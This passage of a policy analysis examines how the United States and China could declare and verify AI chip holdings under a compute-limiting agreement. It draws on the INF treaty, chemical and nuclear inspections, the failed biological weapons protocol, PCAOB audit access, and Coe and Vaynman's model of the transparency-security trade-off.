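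Smuggled chips would be harder for Beijing to declare than any others, because the foreign suppliers may have broken US law. If Beijing listed the chips with their serial numbers and owners, US prosecutors could trace who had sold them, and Washington could impose sanctions on the buyers. Companies would have a reason to hide these chips from Beijing, which would itself have a reason not to ask about them. If smuggling is at the top of Epoch AI's range, a declaration without these chips would leave out more than a million H100e. The two governments might have to agree not to use declarations to punish past sales.

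### Can Beijing rely on what local officials report?

Beijing depends on provincial and city governments to carry out many of its policies, including most energy reviews. This creates what economists call a principal–agent problem, in which a principal (here the central government) gives a task to an agent whose interests differ from its own. Chinese local officials advance their careers by delivering growth, investment and prestige. An AI developer or a large data centre can provide all three, so officials may protect it from inspectors or help it with its paperwork.

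China's campaign against air pollution shows how this can happen. After Beijing announced a five-year clean-air plan in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong, two heavily industrial provinces, under-reported emissions, disabled air-quality monitors and delayed enforcement to protect their factories. This changed only after the central government sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities.

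A Chinese local government that wants to meet a target or attract subsidies currently has a reason to exaggerate its computing capacity. Under an agreement that capped chips, its officials would have a reason to hide some of that capacity, as officials in Hebei did with smoke. Beijing therefore could not assume that its figures would be as accurate under such a cap as they are now.

Companies may mislead both levels of government. The online retailer Pinduoduo distributed a shopping app that exploited flaws in Android phones to collect users' data, and the company's internal overseers were too weak to stop it. An AI developer could split a prohibited training run among several clusters, each small enough to fall below a reporting threshold, and get its own review board to certify each cluster.

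*A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would rely on national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making". China is unlikely to create such a regulator. The electricity regulator it set up in 2003 never gained control of prices or investment, and the government abolished it ten years later.

But a regulator can be competent without being independent. China's civil nuclear industry has a good safety record by most accounts, although its regulators belong to ministries led by the Communist Party. Those regulators have technical expertise and strong support from the central leadership, and they work with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. A chip regulator organised the same way could get better figures than one that relied on provincial governments.

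The comparison with nuclear power is limited because a few state-owned companies run China's nuclear power stations, which are large, few in number and hard to move. AI chips are spread among many competing companies, some of them private, and a lorry can carry thousands of them. The pollution campaign, in which central inspectors improved compliance, may be a closer comparison. The evidence suggests that Beijing could check its companies' chips reasonably well if it made this a priority and sent its own inspectors, but it does not show that Beijing has done so.

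### Whose declaration would the other side believe?

Other governments would probably believe a US declaration, but Washington has almost nothing to declare today. A president and Congress could change that within a year or two. Beijing would probably not be believed, and it may also lack the data for a full declaration. It has more information about computing capacity than Washington does, but no public evidence shows that it has a reliable count of chips by owner and site. If the two governments had to exchange declarations next month, both would probably have to send their companies a questionnaire first.

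It would be harder to make the two governments' declarations equally believable, because that depends on people the declaring government does not control. Suppose Washington left a Google data centre with 200,000 H100e out of its declaration. Local officials would have issued permits, a utility would have connected the power, and contractors would have worked on the site. Any of them could contradict the declaration, often without knowing it existed. Google might also have to mislead its shareholders about its spending, and its executives would risk prosecution.

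An omission is much harder to keep secret when many people know about it. If 200 people know, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that it stays secret for the year is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. If harsher punishments reduce each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the chance of secrecy rises to 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent. The individual chances are invented, and people who work together are not really independent, but a modest difference in each person's willingness to talk can greatly change how long a secret lasts.

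American whistleblowers also have some legal protection. The US securities regulator can pay them 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in large cases, and California's SB 53 protects employees who report serious AI risks. But these laws were not written for chip declarations. An employee who gave the figures directly to Chinese officials might face charges of economic espionage, so Beijing would have to hope the employee went to a journalist, a regulator or a member of Congress instead. A law implementing the agreement could make false reports a crime and protect anyone who exposed them.

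Reporters and political opponents would have their own reasons to look for omissions. A newspaper would gain readers by proving that the government had lied to China, and the opposition party could hold hearings. Companies might report on each other too, since a firm that obeyed a cap would not want a competitor to escape it.

These pressures work best against cheating by companies. If the government itself hid a cluster, it could classify the project and prosecute anyone who disclosed it. The US Air Force flew the F-117 stealth aircraft for about seven years before acknowledging the programme in 1988, although thousands of people must have known. Chinese officials would also remember that American policy can change quickly, as when the reporting duty in Biden's order ended after less than 15 months. They might believe one year's American declaration but doubt that another would follow the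 next year.

China's secrecy laws discourage outsiders from confirming or disputing the government's figures. The State Secrets Law gives officials wide discretion over what to classify. The Counter-Espionage Law, which China expanded in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security, so an engineer who told a foreign researcher about an undeclared data centre could face a long prison sentence. The Data Security Law requires companies to get official approval before they give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies.

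None of this would prevent Beijing from making a declaration, because it can approve its own disclosures. The Data Security Law allows officials to handle foreign requests under treaties or on the basis of "equality and reciprocity". American law mainly makes it difficult for the government to disclose companies' secrets, so a Chinese declaration might be easier to produce than an American one. It might also be worth less to the country that received it, because Chinese law makes it dangerous for others to contradict the government.

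China has some independent records. Its commercial press has reported on half-empty data centres, and public bodies publish tenders for equipment. In 2024 Reuters used such tenders to identify ten Chinese organisations that had obtained servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Alibaba's foreign shareholders can sue it in American courts. But the Chinese government can close many of these sources when they become inconvenient, and it limited foreign access to several corporate and academic databases in 2022 and 2023.

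Sales records from Nvidia, memory makers and foreign cloud companies are better substitutes because Beijing cannot alter them, but they contain little information about Ascend chips made entirely in China.

Beijing could also make it harder for itself to lie by giving the United States electricity readings from declared sites, delivery records from SMIC and Huawei, and lists of serial numbers. A false entry in one set of records would then conflict with the others. A government that controlled all the records could still forge them consistently, though this becomes harder as they grow in number and have to match evidence from satellites and foreign suppliers. Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to rely on one another's word, so their draft combines mandatory reports with supply-chain records, power monitoring, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. China has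 no close equivalent to a hostile press, so the credibility of its declarations would depend more on letting foreigners check the paperwork against the chips.

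## Have foreign inspectors been let into private companies before?

Governments have let foreign inspectors into private companies for decades, mainly in the chemical and nuclear industries. Companies tolerate the visits partly because the rules specify in advance what an inspector may see. Under the usual method, called managed access, inspectors see enough to confirm or refute a particular claim, and the owner may cover, remove or switch off anything irrelevant to it. The United States and China both host such inspections. Since 2022 China has also let US inspectors read the files of Chinese companies' auditors, after refusing for more than a decade.

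### Why did Soviet monitors watch a factory in Utah?

The first case is the 1987 *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each gave the other a list of its missiles and launchers, with their locations, and updated it every six months. Inspectors could visit the declared bases and count the missiles and launchers there. Each country could make 20 of these visits a year at first and 10 a year by the end, for a total of 185 over 13 years.

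Those visits did not cover missile factories, which had a separate arrangement. A Soviet plant at Votkinsk assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed, but one of its stages looked much like a stage of the banned SS-20. The United States therefore wanted monitors at the plant's gate day and night. No American factory posed the same problem, so the United States had to accept monitors at the gate of a former missile plant instead.

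The Soviet Union chose to inspect Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna, Utah, where the private company Hercules had made motors for the Pershing II missile until June 1987, a year before the treaty took effect. The plant still made other rocket motors. It was the only US defence plant that Soviet personnel inspected continuously, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter from an official US history. The two countries had equal inspection rights, although only the United States had a pressing need to use them.

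The Soviet monitors worked outside the plant. Hercules put a double fence about three kilometres long around the site and sent all large loads out by a single road. Between 400 and 500 vehicles came and went each week, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The monitors could weigh and measure departing vehicles but did not search those too small to hold the longest stage of a Pershing II. The Americans had to declare any larger vehicle before it reached the gate. If they declared that it held no missile, the monitors could look inside. The Americans also had to prove that any large covered object was harmless.

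At Votkinsk, US monitors could measure the container of a declared missile and take an X-ray image of its contents. Eight times a year, they could also have a container opened, but the missile had to stay inside. The Soviets had the same right to imaging equipment at Magna and chose not to use it. They also delayed the American X-ray machine at Votkinsk until the two countries agreed on technical changes, and it began working in March 1990.

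US officials protected Hercules's other work mainly by limiting where the monitors went. Employees had security training, and Americans escorted the monitors and confirmed their measurements. The general in charge promised "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more". Each country could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant, and the monitoring ended on 31 May 2001, according to DTRA, the US Defense Department's threat-reduction agency.

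The Soviet Union had resisted intrusive inspection for decades, including in talks on a nuclear test ban. But in 1987 it surprised the Americans by accepting their proposal for inspections at any time and place, and was willing to go further than they were, according to declassified records from the National Security Archive (2019). A closed government can evidently change its position quickly if its leader wants an agreement, but China's leaders may or may not want one on chips.

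### How do inspectors check chemical plants?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers ordinary factories because many useful chemicals are also ingredients of weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks but can be converted into mustard gas in one step. Companies report their production to their own government, which declares the plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW then sends its own international staff to some of the roughly 5,000 plants open to inspection worldwide.

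The rules depend on how easily someone could make a weapon from the chemical:

| Type of chemical | Declare above (tonnes a year) | Inspect above (tonnes a year) | Minimum notice | Usual maximum visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, such as thiodiglycol | 1 for most | 10 for most | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene, used in plastics | 30 | 200 | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Most other organic chemicals | 200 | 200 | 120 hours | 24 hours |

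A country can receive at most 20 inspections a year of plants in the last two rows, or three plus 5 per cent of its declared plants if that is lower. A country with 100 such plants can therefore receive eight inspections, and one with 340 or more can receive 20. Countries with very large chemical industries, such as China, have the same ceiling as much smaller producers.

The convention describes managed access in unusual detail. For inspections of suspected sites, it allows the host to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether a listed substance is present. The host can let inspectors enter only some of the buildings, which the inspectors pick at random. The OPCW's instruments can work in a "blinded" mode that identifies only the chemicals relevant to the convention, so an inspector does not learn the recipe for a company's new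 pesticide. A government can also reject individual inspectors in advance.

Congress added protections in the 1998 law that put the convention into effect in the United States. If a company refuses a routine inspection, the government must obtain an administrative warrant from a court. For a visit prompted by another country's accusation, it needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause. Companies can seek compensation from the US government if they lose property because of an inspector's misconduct. The public cannot obtain companies' confidential information through freedom-of-information requests. The Senate also insisted that no sample taken in the United States go to a foreign laboratory.

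The 1998 law also lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. The convention contains no such exemption, and critics warned that other governments would copy the US one. The United States was also late to declare its commercial plants, doing so in 2000, about two years after inspectors began visiting factories in other countries.

The two countries therefore accepted the same treaty, but the United States gave itself a way out. China declares its plants every year and by its own count has hosted several hundred inspections. The OPCW has never publicly found China in breach, but the US State Department says it cannot certify that China complies, because of doubts about China's past weapons programme and about military research on drugs that could incapacitate people.

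Routine visits to declared factories cannot settle those doubts. The convention allows any member to demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, but no government has ever asked for one. The chemical system has been good at checking whether declarations are correct, but governments have hardly tested whether it can show that declarations are complete.

### Why did Washington open nuclear plants it could have kept closed?

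The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency checks that nobody diverts uranium or plutonium from civil plants to weapons. The United States, China and the three other recognised nuclear powers have no such duty.

West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries objected to inspections while the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was being negotiated. They feared that inspections would cost their nuclear companies money and expose their processes to foreign rivals, while American competitors went uninspected. In December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson offered to open US civil nuclear plants to inspection too, except those with direct national-security significance. This offered little direct security benefit, since a country that already has nuclear weapons has no need to divert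 fuel secretly from a power station. The offer mainly showed foreign companies that their American competitors would also accept inspections.

Johnson's promise became a formal agreement with the IAEA in 1980, and China made its own voluntary offer in 1989. Each government lists the plants that the agency may inspect, and the agency chooses among them. The US list covers more than 200 facilities, including commercial reactors and fuel factories. China's list is much shorter, but inspectors have worked at an enrichment plant in Shaanxi and at a research reactor near Beijing. The agency inspects few plants in either country because its budget is limited and the visits reveal little about proliferation.

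At a plant under safeguards, the operator keeps a ledger of its nuclear material and the government sends reports to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the ledger with what they find, count fuel assemblies by serial number, and leave cameras and tamper-evident seals behind. The agency has to keep commercial information confidential.

The two countries' obligations differ more in the additional protocols they later signed. An additional protocol gives the IAEA more information and access so it can look for undeclared activities. China's took effect in 2002 and mainly commits Beijing to report nuclear trade and cooperation with countries that have no nuclear weapons. The American one took effect in 2009 and contains almost all the obligations other countries accept. It also has a national-security exclusion that lets Washington withhold sites and information, and it allows managed access to protect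 commercial secrets.

The United States accepted wider duties than China without demanding an exact match, because it wanted other countries to accept inspections. That reason would be weaker in a two-party agreement on chips. It could matter more if Washington and Beijing wanted the Gulf states or Malaysia to declare their data centres too.

### Why did the same approach fail for biology?

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but provides for no inspectors. Between 1995 and 2001, negotiators drafted a protocol that would have created an international inspection body. Governments would have declared their biological defence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain production plants, including some owned by drug companies. The body's staff would have made short visits to randomly selected declared sites, with the host controlling access. They could also have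 investigated suspected violations more thoroughly.

The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would put military and business secrets at risk. A vaccine plant uses mostly the same equipment as a germ-weapons plant, and a laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample and destroy the evidence within hours. American drug companies, which lead the world industry, had lobbied against random visits. Russian officials had visited Pfizer sites in Indiana and Connecticut in 1994 under a separate arrangement, which had hardened their opposition.

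Many US allies thought managed access could protect the companies, and China was among the countries that wanted negotiations to continue, although it had its own reservations about visits. The United States, the more open of the two countries, refused inspection on terms that would have been the same for both.

The chemical industry had taken the opposite view a decade earlier. American chemical companies advised the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and several governments held trial inspections at working plants before the text was final. The companies wanted to distance themselves from poison gas. Many of the products covered by the convention are also bulk goods with few secrets, whereas a drug company may depend for years on one patented product and the process for making it.

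Only half of Mahley's argument applies to chips. Unlike biological agents, GPUs can't be grown from a small sample or easily disposed of, so inspectors who count them have a much better chance of learning something useful. But AI companies have at least as many secrets as drug makers, and more political influence than Pfizer had in 2001.

### How did US inspectors get into Chinese audit files?

In the last case, the United States gained access to Chinese records that Beijing had long withheld. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron. The board inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States, including accounting firms abroad. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and read the work papers, the notes and evidence behind the auditor's opinion.

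Chinese authorities refused to let the PCAOB inspect firms in China, citing sovereignty and state secrets. The dispute became urgent in April 2020, when Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that employees had invented about $300 million of sales. In December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act.

The PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* explains that the act requires the board to determine whether a foreign government's position prevents it from fully inspecting accounting firms. If it does, the US securities regulator, the SEC, must make companies that use those firms disclose the problem. The SEC originally had to ban trading in their shares after three consecutive years of obstruction, but Congress later shortened this to two.

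The board made that finding about mainland China and Hong Kong in 2021. Alibaba joined the SEC's list of affected companies in July 2022. By then about 200 companies faced delisting, according to Accounting Today's *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh warning on China inspections*.

The PCAOB signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry on 26 August 2022. The American side said its inspectors could choose any firm and any audit, see complete work papers, keep what they needed and interview staff directly. The Chinese side, however, said the Americans would obtain documents through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in interviews. Chinese officials stressed that each country could inspect accounting firms in the other. In practice only the United States had much use for this right, because American companies do not list their shares in mainland China.

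Inspectors arrived in Hong Kong in September. They chose to inspect KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, without consulting the Chinese government, according to the business news site TMTPost. PricewaterhouseCoopers audits Alibaba, and Reuters reported that Alibaba's audit was among the first the board selected. Inspectors agreed to read some personal data without taking copies.

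The inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they examined, which suggests they saw more than a tidied set of papers. In December the board announced it had obtained complete access and withdrew its 2021 findings. It credited the threat of delisting for this access, according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms*.

The board has since used its access to punish firms. It fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million in November 2023, according to the PCAOB's *All International Updates*. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025) reports that the board permanently barred a Hong Kong firm in July 2025 over work that included audits of Luckin.

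American officials are not fully satisfied with China's compliance. Roland (2026), in *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance on audit deal*, reported in February that the SEC's chairman wanted new board members to examine suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. The board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China in October, the first such visit by a head of the board. He watched an inspection in Shanghai and met Chinese regulators in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). The American side said it would not lower its standards in China and cooperation depended on continued full access, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). The arrangement has lasted four years, but the board could again find that China was obstructing its inspections.

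The access also has two large gaps. Chinese companies need official approval before they give state secrets to an auditor, so inspectors who see all of the auditor's work papers may still miss information that Beijing withheld. Companies can also avoid inspection by delisting. Two weeks before the protocol, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Beijing opened the files of companies like Alibaba, which had much to lose from delisting, while some of its most sensitive companies avoided inspection altogether.

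### Which of these methods would work for AI chips?

Declarations would be the easiest part of the chemical and nuclear systems to copy. In both, a company reports to its own government, which takes responsibility for the declaration abroad, so Google would not have to negotiate with Beijing, or Huawei with Washington. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau behind the abandoned reports on AI clusters, already collects declarations from chemical companies and escorts OPCW inspectors around their plants. A law on chips could reuse the 1998 act's provisions on warrants, compensation and confidentiality.

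Managed access could also work in a data centre if inspectors only had to count chips. Suppose inspectors visited the largest data centre of the hypothetical company Halden after receiving a list of every server's serial number and position. Halden could cover its network cables, hide customers' names and switch off the screens. The inspectors would then choose racks at random, and staff would open them so the inspectors could compare the chips with the list. Because Halden could not know which racks they would choose, falsifying many entries would be risky.

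Such a visit would keep Halden's customers and models mostly private, but inspectors would learn little about what the chips were doing, so an agreement that restricted training would need further checks. Chips on military or intelligence sites would be harder still to inspect, since even the building's layout might be secret. Harack and colleagues list keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites as a best practice.

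Gate monitoring would work badly at data centres. At Magna, the monitors could ignore any load less than 3.68 metres long because it was too short to contain a missile stage. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms and fits in a van. Data centres also constantly receive new equipment and send out broken parts, so monitors would have to search a large share of the traffic. Monitoring might work better at the few plants that package AI chips, where serial numbers could be recorded before the chips are shipped to different places. Nuclear inspectors keep similar records, but a large power reactor often holds fewer than 200 fuel assemblies, while Google alone has millions of chips.

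The biggest difference between these cases and AI data centres may be commercial importance. Hercules had already stopped making the motors that concerned the Soviet Union, and a day's visit to a bulk chemicals plant threatens little of its owner's business. AI data centres are among the most valuable assets of the world's largest companies, and they hold other companies' data. Their owners could block an agreement in Washington, as drug companies helped to do in 2001, unless they helped design the inspections. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) also expect workable arrangements to require testing and industry involvement. Trial inspections at a few commercial data centres would be an obvious start, and neither government would need a treaty to hold them.

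The audit dispute suggests that Beijing can open company records when the consequences of refusing are serious enough. Washington could try something similar by selling advanced chips only to Chinese companies that let inspectors count their fleets. That might persuade Alibaba, which wants Nvidia's chips. It would have much less effect on Huawei, which makes its own chips and has no American share listing to lose.

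## Does reciprocity favour the more closed side?

Both governments say they want reciprocity. On 10 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in New York that he wanted a relationship with China based on "balance and reciprocity", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the same event China's ambassador, Xie Feng, said Xi and Trump had agreed to build a relationship of "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026), a report from 凤凰网 (the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV). Xie's word for reciprocity, *duideng*, can also mean equal standing. Both men were talking about the relationship as a whole. In an agreement on AI chips, reciprocity could mean at least four things.

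Equal limits would put both countries under the same ceiling. Equal access would give each country the same right to visit, photograph or ask questions. Equal information would mean that each learned as much as it revealed. Equal sacrifice would mean that each gave up something comparable, whether computing power, money or secrets.

An agreement can meet some of these standards and fail others. Suppose an open country has 15 million H100e and a closed one has 3 million. Both accept a ceiling of 5 million, and each may inspect ten randomly chosen data centres in the other country every year. Public records already show roughly what is in 70 per cent of the open country's sites, but only 20 per cent of the closed country's. Secret military work also takes place at 10 per cent of the open country's sites and 40 per cent of the closed country's.

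| Meaning of reciprocity | Measure | Open country | Closed country | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal limits | Ceiling on chips | 5 million H100e | 5 million H100e | Yes |
| Equal access | Inspections received a year | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Equal information | Inspections that tell the other country about a site's chips for the first time | 3 | 8 | No |
| Equal cost | Chips it must switch off | 10 million H100e | None | No |
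| Equal cost | Inspections of sites with military secrets | 1 | 4 | No |

Each country could call the agreement unfair, the open one because it would give up two thirds of its computing power, and the closed one because it would admit foreigners to four secret sites a year.

The Soviet Union provoked a similar complaint in 1957, when it proposed that each side photograph about 7 million square kilometres of the other's territory from the air. That was about three quarters of the United States but less than a third of the Soviet Union. A London newspaper objected that Soviet planes would see all of America while Western planes would get "only half a look at Russia", according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Open Sky Plan*. The newspaper exaggerated both shares, but it was right that equal areas would leave much more of the Soviet Union unseen.

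### Why can't countries simply allow more inspections?

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why countries seldom agree to limit weapons, even though an agreement could save them money. They argue that fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a country could prove its compliance by letting inspectors look everywhere. But the inspectors would also learn things that could help their own government in a war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Harack and colleagues consider it the central political challenge for some of the AI agreements they study.

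In Coe and Vaynman's model, one country could arm secretly while another monitors it. If the monitor detects cheating, it can end the agreement and respond with war, sanctions or more weapons of its own. Let *p* be the chance that monitoring reveals cheating in a given period, and *s* the chance that the cheat finishes its new weapon in that period. *G* is what the cheat gains from the weapon, compared with what it would get if the monitor caught and punished it, and *k* is the cost of trying. *V* is the extra value that the agreement creates, which is the most the monitor could offer as a reward for complying. Ignoring a small discount for future benefits, the monitor can deter cheating if:

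(*s* + *p*(1 − *s*)) × *V* ≥ *s* × *G* − *k*

The left side is what the cheat expects to lose. It forfeits the reward if the monitor catches it before it finishes the weapon, or if it finishes, because in the model everyone then finds out. The right side is what it expects to gain. Suppose *V* is 10, *G* is 60, *k* is 1 and *s* is 0.1. The right side is then 5, and *p* must be at least 0.44. If the cheat can work faster, so that *s* is 0.15, the right side rises to 8 and *p* must be at least 0.76.

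A hidden fleet of 100,000 H100s could finish a large training run in about a month, so monitors would need a good chance of finding it within weeks.

The other condition protects the country under inspection:

*E*(*p*) + *R* ≤ *T*

*T* is the total value that the two countries share under the agreement. *R* is what the inspected country could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. *E*(*p*) is what the monitor could get by breaking the agreement and using what its inspectors had learned. Closer monitoring reveals more, so *E*(*p*) rises with *p*. Once *E*(*p*) and *R* add up to more than *T*, no division of *T* gives both countries a reason to keep the agreement.

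An agreement with inspections needs a value of *p* that is at least *a*, the lowest that deters cheating, and at most *b*, the highest that is safe for the inspected country. When *a* is greater than *b*, no level of inspection works. But if satellites and spies alone can raise *p* to *a*, the countries don't need inspections. If inspections revealed nothing except whether a country was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

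Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, classify technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones and by how closely the two uses are integrated. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look like civilian ones. AI data centres are large and fairly easy to recognise, but the same chips could serve an online shop and an intelligence agency on the same day.

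*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers how monitors could check a declared training run under an agreement between the United States and China. They might ask how many chips a site has, how the owner has connected them, how busy they are and what data passes between them. The answers could also show how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support the military.

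A government may therefore refuse inspections even when it has nothing forbidden to hide. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, according to Coe and Vaynman, but it continued to obstruct inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that guarded him. Inspectors had good reason to visit, since that service was also responsible for concealing weapons work. But the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. The United States could make a similar mistake if it treated every Chinese refusal as proof of a secret cluster.

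### What if one country starts out more closed?

Coe and Vaynman expect closed countries to face a worse trade-off. An open country has already published much of what inspectors might notice, and civilian companies often own the sites they would inspect. In a closed country, inspectors might also learn about the state of the economy, corruption or divisions within the government.

A simplified example shows how this affects the number of inspections. Suppose that two governments each want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a hidden cluster within a year. Without inspections, they have a 60 per cent chance of detecting one in the open country and a 20 per cent chance in the closed country. Each inspection has an independent 10 per cent chance of exposing a cluster that they would otherwise miss. If *u* is the chance of detection without inspections, the chance with *n* inspections is:

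1 − (1 − *u*) × 0.9ⁿ

Suppose also that each inspection reduces the open country's security by one point and the closed country's by two, and that neither will accept a loss of more than 20 points.

| | Open country | Closed country |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection without inspections | 60 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Inspections needed for an 80 per cent chance | 7 | 14 |
| Security lost in those inspections | 7 points | 28 points |
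| Most inspections it will accept | 20 | 10 |
| Number that satisfies both conditions | 7 to 20 | None |

To provide the same assurance as the open country, the closed country would have to accept twice as many inspections and lose four times as much security, so it would refuse even if it had no hidden cluster.

If both countries instead accepted ten inspections, the chance of detection would rise from 60 to 86 per cent in the open country and from 20 to 72 per cent in the closed one. Reciprocity would give the open country's government more new information, because its chance of detecting a violation by its rival would rise by 52 percentage points, against 26 for the closed country's government. The closed country's government would still have the higher final level of assurance.

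A 1951 CIA estimate, quoted by Coe and Vaynman, compared what the United States and the Soviet Union would each learn from inspecting the other's armed forces. The CIA expected the United States to gain more in general information, such as the state of the economy and the quality of equipment, because Soviet society was so closed. But it thought that the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of American atomic research. The United States had more to lose in that field because its technology was more advanced, even though it was the more open country.

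The same could be true of AI. American companies own far more chips and have the leading models, so Chinese inspectors might learn a great deal in a US data centre. If each inspection harmed the open country by three points instead of one, it would accept only six inspections, one fewer than the seven it needs to accept. In Coe and Vaynman's two-sided model, a trade-off too severe for either country prevents an agreement. Protecting American companies' secrets could therefore prevent an agreement that China was willing to sign.

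The example uses invented numbers, but it also illustrates what could help. If better satellites raised the chance of detection in the closed country from 20 to 50 per cent, nine inspections would be enough. If inspectors accepted covered equipment and limits on their routes, and this cut the loss per inspection from 2 points to 1.25, the country could accept 16 inspections and the agreement would need only 14. If the other government accepted a 70 per cent chance of detection, ten inspections would be enough.

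### Does this explain what happened in the Cold War?

At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. He later described the plan, which became known as Open Skies, as "reciprocal aerial inspection" in his *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1955).

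The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev rejected Eisenhower's plan at a buffet that evening. Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, recorded that his reaction was "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said that flights would merely confirm the fragmentary information both countries' intelligence services already had. He wanted to reduce weapons first, and objected that the plan would leave them at the same level or even let them increase. Eisenhower suggested to Marshal Zhukov that Zhukov would have paid a great many roubles during the war for good aerial photographs of the enemy. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime, and the military value of such photographs was presumably one reason the plan worried them.

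Open Skies offered equal access, but the Americans would have learned much more because Soviet officials could already read American newspapers and buy detailed maps. In *Statement by Mr. Allen W. Dulles to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee*, the CIA's director later complained that great areas of the Soviet Union were "curtained off to the outside world".

Secrecy also hid Soviet weakness. Khrushchev claimed to have numerous intercontinental missiles, according to the State Department's account of the U-2 incident, but American satellite photographs showed in 1961 that he had very few.

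Open countries can have weaknesses to hide too. Coe and Vaynman found that Britain resisted inspections in the early 1930s because some of its military stocks had fallen dangerously low. Ministers feared that if France saw the "bareness of the cupboard", it would stop believing Britain's promise to help defend France. China might refuse a detailed chip count for a similar reason, for example if inspectors would find that many of Huawei's chips were idle or unreliable.

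The State Department's historians say Khrushchev was continuing a policy of rejecting international inspections "in any form". But in 1959 the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections in Antarctica, where it had few military secrets. This suggests it objected mainly to what inspectors might see.

The talks on banning nuclear tests ran into a similar obstacle. Seismic instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious events. By early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, since neither came from a scientific measurement.

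A simple calculation supports him. If there were 50 unexplained tremors in a year and one was a secret test, three random inspections would have a 6 per cent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14 per cent chance. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, and a country would probably need several tests to develop a weapon. But it would be hard to argue that three inspections were useless if seven were enough to be safe.

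According to a secret American paper from 1963, US officials thought the Soviet government's main worry was that inspectors might find information useful for an attack on its forces. The Soviet government also disliked having an authority on its territory that it did not control. The two governments still disagreed about how many inspections there should be and how they would work. That year they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, the only ones that required inspections.

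By the end of the 1960s both countries had satellites that could photograph missile silos. In 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers. Neither agreement provided for inspectors. Under both, each country was to check compliance with its own "national technical means" and promised not to interfere with the other's. The two countries also promised not to impede verification by deliberate concealment, though neither had to change its existing construction practices.

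Coe and Vaynman argue that better satellites made the 1972 agreements possible, after a similar proposal to freeze missile forces had failed in 1964. The interim agreement limited launchers because the countries could use satellites to count silos, but not the missiles inside them or in storage. The Soviet Union remained a closed country, but satellites let the Americans see enough for that particular agreement.

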